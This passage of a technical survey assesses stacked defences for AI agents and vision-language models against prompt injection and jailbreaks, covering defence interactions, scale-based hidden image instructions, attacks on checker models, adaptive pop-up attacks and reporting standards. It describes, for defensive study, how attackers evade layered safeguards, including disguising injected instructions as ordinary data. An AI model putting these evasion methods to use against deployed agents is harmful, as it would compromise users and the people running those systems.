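To find out why the four-layer stack failed, three members of the team compared its 38 failed tasks with runs of the same tasks under smaller sets of defences. They traced 30 failures to interactions between defences and six to a single defence. The causes of the other two were unclear.

Some failures occur because an earlier defence removes information that a later step needs. In one task, the user wanted the agent to post an exact sentence in the Slack channel with the most members. A paraphrasing defence changed "everybody" to "everyone", along with other words. The agent and TaskShield both worked from the altered request, so the agent posted the wrong sentence, although it chose the correct channel. Giving both the original request fixed this.

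TaskShield also blocked the message in some runs because it hadn't received the membership lists that justified the choice of channel. Forwarding the lists fixed this in three repeated comparisons, and withholding them brought the failure back. The failure also occurred when TaskShield was the only defence, so even a single checker needs the evidence that justifies an action.

The order of the defences can matter too. CommandSans ignores any text shorter than eight characters, but Spotlighting's marker is eight characters long, so CommandSans checks even short text once it has been marked. One user asked the agent to add the title "Help me" to a file. Spotlighting marked the words, CommandSans deleted "Help" as an instruction, and the agent wrote only "me". Running CommandSans first prevented the error, but reordering doesn't always work. When PromptArmor and CommandSans were combined, they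 removed details that the task needed, whichever ran first.

Other failures came from defences altering text they should have left alone. Spotlighting attached its marker to a file's ID number, so the agent requested a file that didn't exist. In a banking task, CommandSans deleted all 13 trusted reminders that another defence had added after the tool results.

The most effective repair to the four-layer stack recorded where each piece of cleaned text had come from. This raised completion of harmless tasks from 5% to 35%, and still no fixed attack succeeded. But 35% is less than half of what Delimiters and ToolFilter achieved together, so a developer would do better to choose that pair than to repair the larger stack.

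### Combined defences on an image model

Defences for vision-language models can also have mild effects alone but severe effects when combined. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, combined defences against harmful requests on LLaVA-1.5. They distinguish a "safety shift", which makes the model more likely to refuse any request, harmful or not, from "harmfulness discrimination", which widens the gap between how readily it refuses harmful and harmless requests. Safety reminders and extra safety training mostly cause a shift, whereas adding a caption or an analysis of the user's intention mostly improves discrimination.

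These are the results for the smaller LLaVA model on MM-SafetyBench:

| Defence | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% |
| Safety reminder | 12% | 96% |
| Caption added to the image | 9% | 98% |
| Caption in place of the image | 16% | 95% |
| Reminder and added caption | 34% | 96% |
| Reminder and caption in place of the image | 96% | 25% |
| Reminder with examples | 15% | 97% |
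| Extra safety training | 20% | 95% |
| Reminder with examples and extra safety training | 60% | 90% |

With both the reminder and the replacement caption in place, the model answered 25% of harmless requests, whereas a developer who had tested them separately would expect about 91%. When the model kept the image as well as the caption, it answered 96%, so removing the image caused the drop. The model may have needed the image to recognise that a request was harmless. The larger LLaVA model still answered 80% without the image.

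Combining two defences that both cause a safety shift gives stronger protection but leads to more refusals of harmless questions that sound unsafe. The share of harmless MOSSBench questions answered was 95% for the reminder with examples, 88% for extra training, and 77% for both together. Long and colleagues found that pairing one defence of each kind usually gave a better balance, though the 25% result came from such a pair. The categories are therefore useful for choosing which combinations to test, but not for predicting how a particular combination will perform.

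### Image layers that remove or alter evidence

Cleaning an image can erase small print that a later layer needs. Lin and colleagues measured how much legibility photos lose when a purifier shrinks them before cleaning them, but the effect on later layers is an inference. A screener that searches for written instructions would find fewer of them in the cleaned image. This does no harm if the model can't read them either, but the model may still be able to read text that is too blurred for the screener.

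Purification can also shift an image's embedding, so a detection threshold set on raw images may no longer fit. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) found that the embeddings of purified images drifted gradually further from those of the clean originals as the purifier took more steps. They did not test whether this drift would affect a detector, but the effect could be large. The detector in the earlier example had an AUROC of 0.93 and a 1% false alarm rate. If purification raised every score by one standard deviation, false alarms would rise to about 9%. If it lowered every score by that much, the detector would catch about 11% of attacks instead of 40%. Model updates can cause the same problem, and the remedy is again to recalibrate.

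Some consistency checks rely on instability that a purifier removes. If a purifier has already denoised an image, CIDER's own denoising may change it little, and CIDER would let it through even if part of the attack had survived. JailGuard and VALD could miss attacks for a similar reason, because they check for disagreement between altered copies. These are inferences from how the methods work.

Added noise can weaken a model's own safety training. Wang and colleagues added random noise to a clean image and gave it to models along with 1,200 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. The share of toxic answers rose from 34.8% to 44.1% for MiniGPT-4, from 50.5% to 57.2% for InternVL2 and from 57.7% to 60.1% for LLaVA-1.5. A smoothing layer that passes noisy copies to a model not prepared for noise could therefore make toxic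 answers more likely. Noise also lowered text-reading scores for InternVL2 and LLaVA but raised MiniGPT-4's.

### A screener that inspects the wrong resolution

Software often resizes an image after a screener has approved it. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 300 images whose hidden instructions become readable only after shrinking. An attack counted as successful only if the model failed to report the instruction at 512 by 512 pixels but reported it at a smaller size.

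| Smaller size, in pixels | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 by 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 by 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 by 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 by 336 | 5.60% |

The danger is greatest for systems that use thumbnails. At image sizes closer to what vision encoders usually receive, the attack rarely worked. A model that reads an instruction also may not obey it. In a test with web agents, the agent did what the attacker wanted in only about 4% of cases.

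These tests measured the change in what a model can read and did not include a separate screener. A screener that reads only the full-size image would probably miss many of the same instructions. Zhao and colleagues propose ScaleGuard, which checks whether an image's content is consistent across sizes. It cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of the clean images used for comparison. Ordinary alterations to the image gave little protection.

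### When the checker becomes a target

An extra checker gives the attacker something else to attack. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, using 200 attack tasks on working copies of shopping, classified-advertising and forum sites. In the image attacks, the attacker could make faint changes to one picture that covered less than 5% of the page, such as their own product photo. These attacks succeeded up to 67% of the time.

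Some of the agents used reflection, in which an evaluator checks after each attempt whether the agent has achieved the user's goal and, if not, writes feedback before the agent tries again. The evaluator reduced attack success by 23% in relative terms (for example, from 40% to about 31%) when the attacker didn't target it. When the attacker targeted both the evaluator and the model choosing the actions, attack success was higher than with no evaluator. The paper gives the relative increase as 15% in one place and 20% in another.

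Agents that use tree search had a similar weakness. They use a value function to score several possible actions, and attacking that function raised attack success by 20% in relative terms.

Wu and colleagues explain these results by mapping how information flows through the agent. Suppose a captioning component passes on the attacker's goal in 80% of runs, and the next model follows it in half of those. The attack then reaches the agent's actions in 40% of runs. Adding a component that receives only trusted information can lower that rate, but adding one that reads the attacker's image gives the attack a second route. Its feedback may steer the agent towards the attacker's goal even when the agent's first attempt was correct.

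The checker's powers therefore matter as much as its accuracy. If it can only block actions, an attacker who fools it gains no more than if there were no checker, although false alarms can still stop legitimate work. If it can also request another attempt, give advice or choose between actions, an attacker who controls its output may gain a new way to influence the agent. DeAction could be vulnerable to this because it explains its rejections to the agent, although its tests showed a large net benefit.

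Later results also show that added defences can backfire. In Ren and colleagues' 2025 tests, guidance from a screening model made Llama 3.2 Vision comply with more harmful requests, even though nobody had attacked the screening model. Chen and colleagues tailored ten attacks to their four-layer stack. One worked with the defences on and none worked with them off, but a difference of one attack is weak evidence.

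### DiffPure-VLM trains the model for the purifier's leftovers

Layers can also strengthen each other if a developer designs them to work together. Wang and colleagues noticed that a purifier running for only a few steps doesn't fully remove a perturbation. The remainder resembles random noise, which is easier to prepare a model for than an attacker's pattern. Their system, DiffPure-VLM, combines this kind of brief purification with a model trained to tolerate such noise.

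The training set has 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 general ones. During training, the software adds noise of varying strength to 70% of the images. Training mainly changes the vision encoder and takes about three hours on one high-end GPU.

The results for MiniGPT-4 show what each part contributes. The figures are the share of toxic answers, with attacks of 32/255.

| Image | Original model | Retrained model |
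|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8% | 16.0% |
| Clean, with added noise | 44.1% | 16.5% |
| Attacked | 59.4% | 53.7% |
| Attacked, then purified | 45.5% | 13.6% |

Retraining alone barely helped against the attack. The purifier alone lowered the attack success rate only to about the level seen for clean images with added noise, which was still high for the original model. Retraining lowered that level, so the two defences together reduced the rate to 13.6%. If each had removed only its own share of successful attacks, about 41% would have remained.

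MiniGPT-4 was the most favourable case. The same combination left rates of 33.4% on InternVL2 and 43.9% on LLaVA, close to the retrained models' rates with clean images. Retraining also lowered scores on MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, by 3.7 points for InternVL2 and 2.7 points for LLaVA.

The fit between the purifier and the noise training may matter less than the design suggests. The purifier cut the rate by 19.3 points, from 70.4% to 51.1%, on a LLaVA model with older safety training, and by 18.6 points on the noise-trained version. Much of the benefit may therefore come from better safety examples. Wang and colleagues do not report any attack optimised through the purifier, so the results apply to fixed attacks.

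### CoDefend adds a protective prefix

*CoDefend* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence for captioning and question answering that combines purifying the image with changing the user's text. The purifier is an image-editing diffusion model trained on pairs of attacked and clean images, so it learns what attacks look like. A language model then writes a short prefix for the user's question. This language model was trained on prefixes that had helped other models answer correctly about purified images, so the second layer was trained on the first layer's output.

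The prefix helped a little when the attacks resembled those used in training. On one set of attacked images, BLIP-2 answered 31.25% of questions correctly without a defence, 62.50% with CoDefend's purifier, and 65.63% with the purifier and prefix together. The percentages imply a test of 32 questions, so the prefix added one correct answer.

It did harm when the attacks were unfamiliar. Zhu and colleagues trained a version on a single kind of attack and tested it on three others. These are BLIP's scores for answering questions:

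| Unfamiliar attack | No defence | Purifier | Purifier and prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLATTACK | 50.42% | 58.82% | 50.42% |
| BSA | 61.83% | 64.12% | 56.49% |
| TRANSFER | 53.54% | 88.98% | 82.68% |

The prefix cancelled the purifier's entire benefit on VLATTACK, and on BSA it left BLIP worse off than with no defence. It did not harm every model, since BLIP-2 gained two points on TRANSFER and MiniGPT-4's score stayed the same. The prefix is meant to add protection against unseen attacks, but the BLIP results are a good reason to leave it out unless tests on the protected model show a benefit.

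The purifier itself is more promising. On clean images, it lowered LLaVA's caption score from 95.13 to 90.96, while DiffPure lowered it to 79.48. Like DiffPure, it also reduced the success of targeted captioning attacks to zero, so there were no successful attacks left for the prefix to prevent in those tests.

### Rules for passing data between layers

A stack should keep the original image and the user's exact request and pass them on separately from any altered versions. Each layer needs a list of what it may change, which should exclude file names, web addresses, prices and click coordinates. If a layer crops or shifts a screenshot, the program must convert the agent's click back to the original coordinates.

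A screener needs to inspect both the original image and the purified version the model will receive, because purification may have removed signs of an attack. It is safer to show the original to a detector that can only raise an alarm than to a judge that advises the agent, since showing it to the judge would undo the purifier's protection.

Detectors that look for traces of perturbation should run before the layers that remove those traces. If a detector has to come later, the developer should set its threshold using images that have passed through the earlier layers, and reset it whenever one of those layers changes.

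An action validator needs the evidence that justifies an action, as the Slack example showed, and should get it from a trusted source where possible. A permission list that checks the browser's real requests is hard for other layers to disrupt, because it doesn't use the image.

Some evidence suggests that rules of this kind help. Chen and colleagues wrote 11 rules based on their experiments and gave them to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to repair six new pairs of defences. Completion of harmless tasks rose from 66.7% to 100% with the rules, but reached only 85.4% when Codex had just the defences' source code. The test was small, with eight harmless tasks per pair. It shows a gain in usefulness but not in security, because no attack had succeeded even before the repairs.

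Repairs can cause new faults. A repair that Codex made from source code alone cut one pair's completion rate on harmless tasks from 100% to 71.4%. After any change, a developer should rerun the whole stack and its subsets on the same harmless tasks and attacks, and remove any layer whose absence improves the results.

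## Attackers who know the whole stack

The fourth premise of the argument for stacking is that an attacker cannot easily get past all the layers at once. This premise can be false even if the layers miss different attacks and don't interfere with one another, because an attacker who knows the layers can search for the rare image that passes all of them.

### What fixed attacks leave untested

A test with fixed attacks measures how many images from a given set get through the stack, but an adaptive attacker needs only one that does. Let $s_i(x')$ be the suspicion score that layer $i$ gives an altered image $x'$, and $\tau_i$ the score at which it raises an alarm. The attacker looks for

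$$\max_{x'}\ \log P(y^*\mid x',q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ s_i(x')<\tau_i\ \text{ for every } i .$$

Each layer adds one condition to the attacker's original problem. If a layer cleans the image, the attack has to survive the cleaning, and if a layer checks actions, the attack has to produce one that it allows.

Suppose five layers each miss 10% of fixed attacks, independently. Only one attack in 100,000 passes all five, so an attacker trying images at random would need about 100,000 attempts. But if the attacker can tell which layers an image fails, and can fix one failure without undoing the others, about ten attempts per layer will do, or 50 in total. The number for a real stack depends on how much feedback the attacker gets and whether changes that get an image past one layer make it fail another, and tests with fixed attacks don't measure either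 of these.

### Combined image defences, 2017 to 2020

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combined defences for image classifiers against attacks made with full knowledge of each defence. It measured the average $\ell_2$ length of the change needed to fool the classifier and get past the defence, so a higher number means a stronger defence.

| Combined defence | Images | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
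|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| 21 classifiers that vote | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | not reported | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not reported | 0.18 |

Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the results differ too much. Its designers chose the two alterations to complement each other, since reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. In their tests, the detector was right 99.74% of the time against attacks that weren't adapted to it. Warren He and colleagues then adapted an attack to the detector and got past it with every image they tried.

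On CIFAR-10, the combination appears weaker than colour reduction alone. An attack on the combination has to meet nearly all the same conditions, so it shouldn't be easier. More likely, the attack on colour reduction alone was poor and 0.945 is too high.

The three detectors were designed separately, so they are the closest match to a stack assembled from published parts. Together they increased the change an attacker had to make to an image by about 60%. Spread evenly over the picture, the change would rise from about 0.5 to 0.8 brightness steps per value, which is still too small to see. Images made to fool one detector also fooled another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair.

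*ATHENA* (2020) is more hopeful. It accepts that two or three alterations are too few to cover every attack, but argues that many weak but varied defences can complement each other. Having many defences is not enough by itself, though, since He and colleagues had already beaten a set of 21 classifiers.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reported that most newly published defences were quickly shown to be incorrect, and attributed this to the difficulty of testing them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences and got around all of them, even though almost all the original papers had included an adaptive attack. Many designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without working out how to change it for their own.

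One of the 13 defences combined two conflicting checks. It rejected an image if random noise changed the classifier's prediction, or if a deliberate attack needed too many steps to change it. An image that tolerates noise usually lies far from the point where its label changes, so it tends to fail the second check, while an image close to that point tends to fail the first. The defence assumed that no adversarial image could pass both. Tramèr and colleagues found images in between that did, and cut accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet without triggering the detector. Conflicting layers therefore protect a system only if no adversarial image can pass them all, and designers are not good at judging that in advance.

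A few of the 13 defences remained partly effective. For example, one classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%, and the team doubted that a better attack would lower it much further.

Attacks refined in stages, with knowledge of the defence, have repeatedly defeated text safeguards too.

### AdaptiveVPI tests web agents

AdaptiveVPI, the November 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests defences against plausible pop-ups. Half of its 360 attack pages are for computer-use agents, which receive only a screenshot. The other half are for browser agents, which also receive a list of the page's buttons and other controls. Each half combines ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes: downloading a file, typing into a fake sign-in form, or granting a permission.

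The adaptive attacker knows how each defence works but does not have its weights. The attacker uses a language model to revise the pop-up's wording and the page's appearance in response to the defence's feedback, for at most ten rounds per page, and is not allowed to perturb pixels.

Zhang and colleagues record attack success at three levels, which shows where a defence intervenes. *Diversion* means the agent reaches the attacker's page, *engagement* means it interacts with that page, and *compromise* means it completes the harmful action. With SnapGuard, the computer-use agent reached the attacker's page in 76.7% of runs in the fixed test but never interacted with it. Under the adaptive attack, it reached the page in 90.8% of runs and interacted with it in 83.3%.

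The table gives compromise rates. A range covers several defences of the same type.

| Defence | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adaptive | Computer-use agent, fixed | Computer-use agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | not tested | 92.0% | not tested |
| WARD, a trained page detector (two sizes) | 87.0–88.7% | 92.0–95.4% | 91.5–92.0% | 96.1–96.3% |
| Simple image, text and prompt-based detectors | 89.3% | 94.3–95.9% | 92.0% | 95.9–96.9% |
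| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Warnings in the agent's prompt (three versions) | 89.4–93.7% | 94.8–97.4% | 96.5–98.7% | 98.7–99.3% |
| Worked examples of caution in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

The adaptive attack compromised the computer-use agent 91.87% of the time on average across ten configurations, and the browser agent 91.99% of the time across eleven. These averages overstate the effect of adaptation, because most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages. The simple detectors had raised no alarms on those pages, so the attack had nothing to evade, and the higher compromise rates with these detectors probably reflect more persuasive pop-ups.

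Adapting the attack made the most difference where a defence had worked in the fixed test. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms in that test came from its measure of how varied the page's edges are, and the attacker controls much of what determines it. DeAction protected the browser agent better against adapted attacks, mainly because it still rejected many requests for permissions. Its results might improve with a stronger judge than the small open model used here, and if the agent could try again after a blocked action instead of having its run stopped, as happened in these tests.

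The attacker doesn't need access to the target agent. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had compromised their main agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, and showed them to two other open models behind the same defences. Average compromise rates were between 84% and 95%. All three agents are fairly small, so these rates are a poor guide to how the leading commercial agents would perform.

Retraining a version of the WARD detector on the attack pages lowered compromise to 0%, but the false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser agent. The 0% was measured on the original pages, not against an attacker who had adapted to the retrained detector.

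Each run used a single defence, so none of the configurations is a true stack. AdaptiveVPI shows that ten rounds are often enough to get past one layer, but not how much harder it is to get past several. It also did not include a permission list on the browser's requests, the defence best suited to this kind of pop-up.

### Tailored attacks on two and four layers

Chen and colleagues attacked three complete stacks in the *Defense Composer* study, though only with text. They wrote the attacks knowing each stack's defences and their order, and ran 100 against each stack. They also ran the same attacks on the agent with no defence, which shows how strong each set of attacks was.

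| Stack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tailored attacks that succeeded | Same tailored attacks, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters, ToolFilter | 0.4% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| TaskShield, CommandSans | 0% | 11.0% | 44.0% |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield, CommandSans | 0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |

The four-layer stack allowed 8.0% of the tailored attacks, the same as the two-layer stack of Delimiters and ToolFilter. With 100 attacks, either true rate could be from about 4% to 15%, so the two may differ modestly. But the four-layer stack had left the agent almost unable to do harmless tasks, and this test provides no evidence that it was more secure in return.

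TaskShield with CommandSans performed best by the last two columns. It let through the most attacks, but it had faced by far the most potent set and cut their success by three quarters, while the four-layer stack cut success by less than half. This difference is not visible from the success rates on the defended agents alone.

An automated attacker with up to five attempts per task also succeeded against all three stacks, on one task in ten for two of them and one in eight for the third. Many of its attacks looked like ordinary data, such as changed billing details or an updated contact link, so a filter had no obvious command to find.

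Attacking only one layer would have made the defences look stronger. When Chen and colleagues wrote attacks against a single defence and tried them on pairs containing it, 2.3% succeeded on average. Those tests used other tasks and only ten cases per pair, but the difference in success rates is a good reason to attack the complete stack.

Equivalent tests on images are missing. Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD, the four-stage image defence, against existing attacks that were not designed to get past its two detectors and its merging of captions. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's text experiments, combining six layers protected only slightly better against an informed attacker than the best single layer.

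### When the conditions work against the attacker

Extra conditions can only shrink the set of images that work. If the change that evades a detector also ruins the attack, the attacker may have nothing left to send. Yeon and colleagues reported this kind of conflict for FlowGuard, and Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VLMShield*, measured it for a small classifier that examines CLIP embeddings of the picture and the prompt. Their attacker knew everything about the detector and divided its effort between producing harmful output and looking harmless. These are the results for attacks on the image:

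| Share of effort spent on evasion | Attacks that passed the detector | Of those, still harmful | Passed and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98% | 100% | 0.98% |
| 50% | 3.21% | 42.62% | 1.37% |
| 100% | 5.04% | 13.17% | 0.66% |

As the attacker tried harder to evade the detector, more attacks got past it, but fewer of them did any harm. The most successful strategy, including those that changed the text, worked 3.82% of the time.

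The trade-off is plausible, but this is weak evidence of its size. In the last row the attacker had stopped trying to cause harm, so harmfulness was bound to fall. Qi and colleagues tried only three ways of dividing the effort, and Tramèr and colleagues warn that attacks with several competing aims often fail because they are hard to tune. An attacker with full access who pursued only evasion managed it just 5% of the time, which is also suspicious given that Villani and colleagues had cut CLIP's own accuracy to 0%. However, the VLMShield detector also examines the text, which an image attack doesn't change.

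Even if a workable image exists, finding it takes time and computing power. An attacker who wants a free download link clicked may give up sooner than one trying to steal a company's private keys.

Layers can also expose an attacker who has to experiment on the live system. If each failed attempt has a 20% chance of prompting an investigation, ten failed attempts will prompt at least one 89% of the time. But someone has to read the alarms, which is unlikely if nearly all of them are false. Detection also fails if the attacker can practise elsewhere, as the transfer results suggest. A developer can make that practice less useful by keeping some components private, and can slow experiments on the live system by limiting attempts and giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the input.

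### Protections that survive disclosure

A certificate is a mathematical proof, so it holds for every change up to a stated size even if the attacker knows the whole defence. But the changes it covers can be tiny, as with Feature-Space Smoothing. In a stack, the proof also applies only to the image that reaches the certified layer. If an earlier layer resizes or cleans the image, it could turn a small change into one that exceeds the stated size.

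Permissions enforced outside the model also still work against an attacker who knows them. If the code is correct and can't be bypassed, an attacker who has read the list of permitted sites still can't make the browser contact any other site. The same is true of CaMeL's data policies, though CaMeL completed only 30% of harmless tasks in Chen and colleagues' tests, compared with 80% for the undefended agent. Knowing the rules does help the attacker look for harmful actions that they allow. For example, false billing details can misdirect a payment that the user has authorised.

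Randomness survives only in part. The attacker can't predict which noise, crop or encoder the defence will pick next, but can know the range of possibilities and aim for an image that works on average:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb E_r\big[\log P_r(y^*\mid x',q)\big],$$

where $r$ stands for the defence's random choices. An image that works for 60% of those choices succeeds 60% of the time, and an attacker who can send it three times succeeds at least once in 94% of cases. MirrorCheck's random choice of encoders is open to this approach if one image can satisfy most of the pool. Randomised smoothing is different, because its proof already concerns the average and so covers an attacker who targets it.

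Trained detectors and learned judges have none of these guarantees. They may still withstand an informed attacker, but the only way to gather evidence of this is to try repeatedly to break them. For the perturbed photo, a developer therefore has only test results and certificates that cover very small perturbations.

### What a test of a stack should report

The last adaptive attack has to come after the defence is final. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) compares it to evaluating a model on its test data, and calls for a new attack whenever the defence changes. In a stack, changing a threshold or swapping two layers counts as a change.

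Tramèr and colleagues advise using fixed attacks only as a basic check and designing the main attack by hand for each defence. They completely broke two defences that a leading automated tool only partly beat. They also recommend keeping the attack simple, because each added part can go wrong.

A report on a stack should then include:

- **The attacker's position.** What the attacker knew, what they could alter, how many attempts they had, and what feedback they received after each.
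- **Separate attacks on the parts and the whole.** The undefended model, each layer, the smaller combinations and the full stack should each face an attack designed for them, with the same goals. The fourth premise holds only if the full stack is clearly harder to beat than its best layer.
- **The best attack on each image.** If one attack works on 30% of images and another on a different 30%, then 60% are vulnerable, though neither attack's own success rate exceeds 30%.
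- **Signs that the attack was strong enough.** More rounds and fresh starting points should make little difference by the end, and a larger perturbation budget should never make the attacker do worse.
- **The cost to ordinary users.** False alarms, completed harmless tasks and delays, all measured at the thresholds used in the attack tests.
- **How far each attack got.** A run that stops at the attacker's sign-in page differs from one that never leaves the shop, and attacks that failed through agent errors need a separate count.
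- **The number of cases and the resulting uncertainty.** Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about the true rate, and it applies only to attackers like the one in the test.
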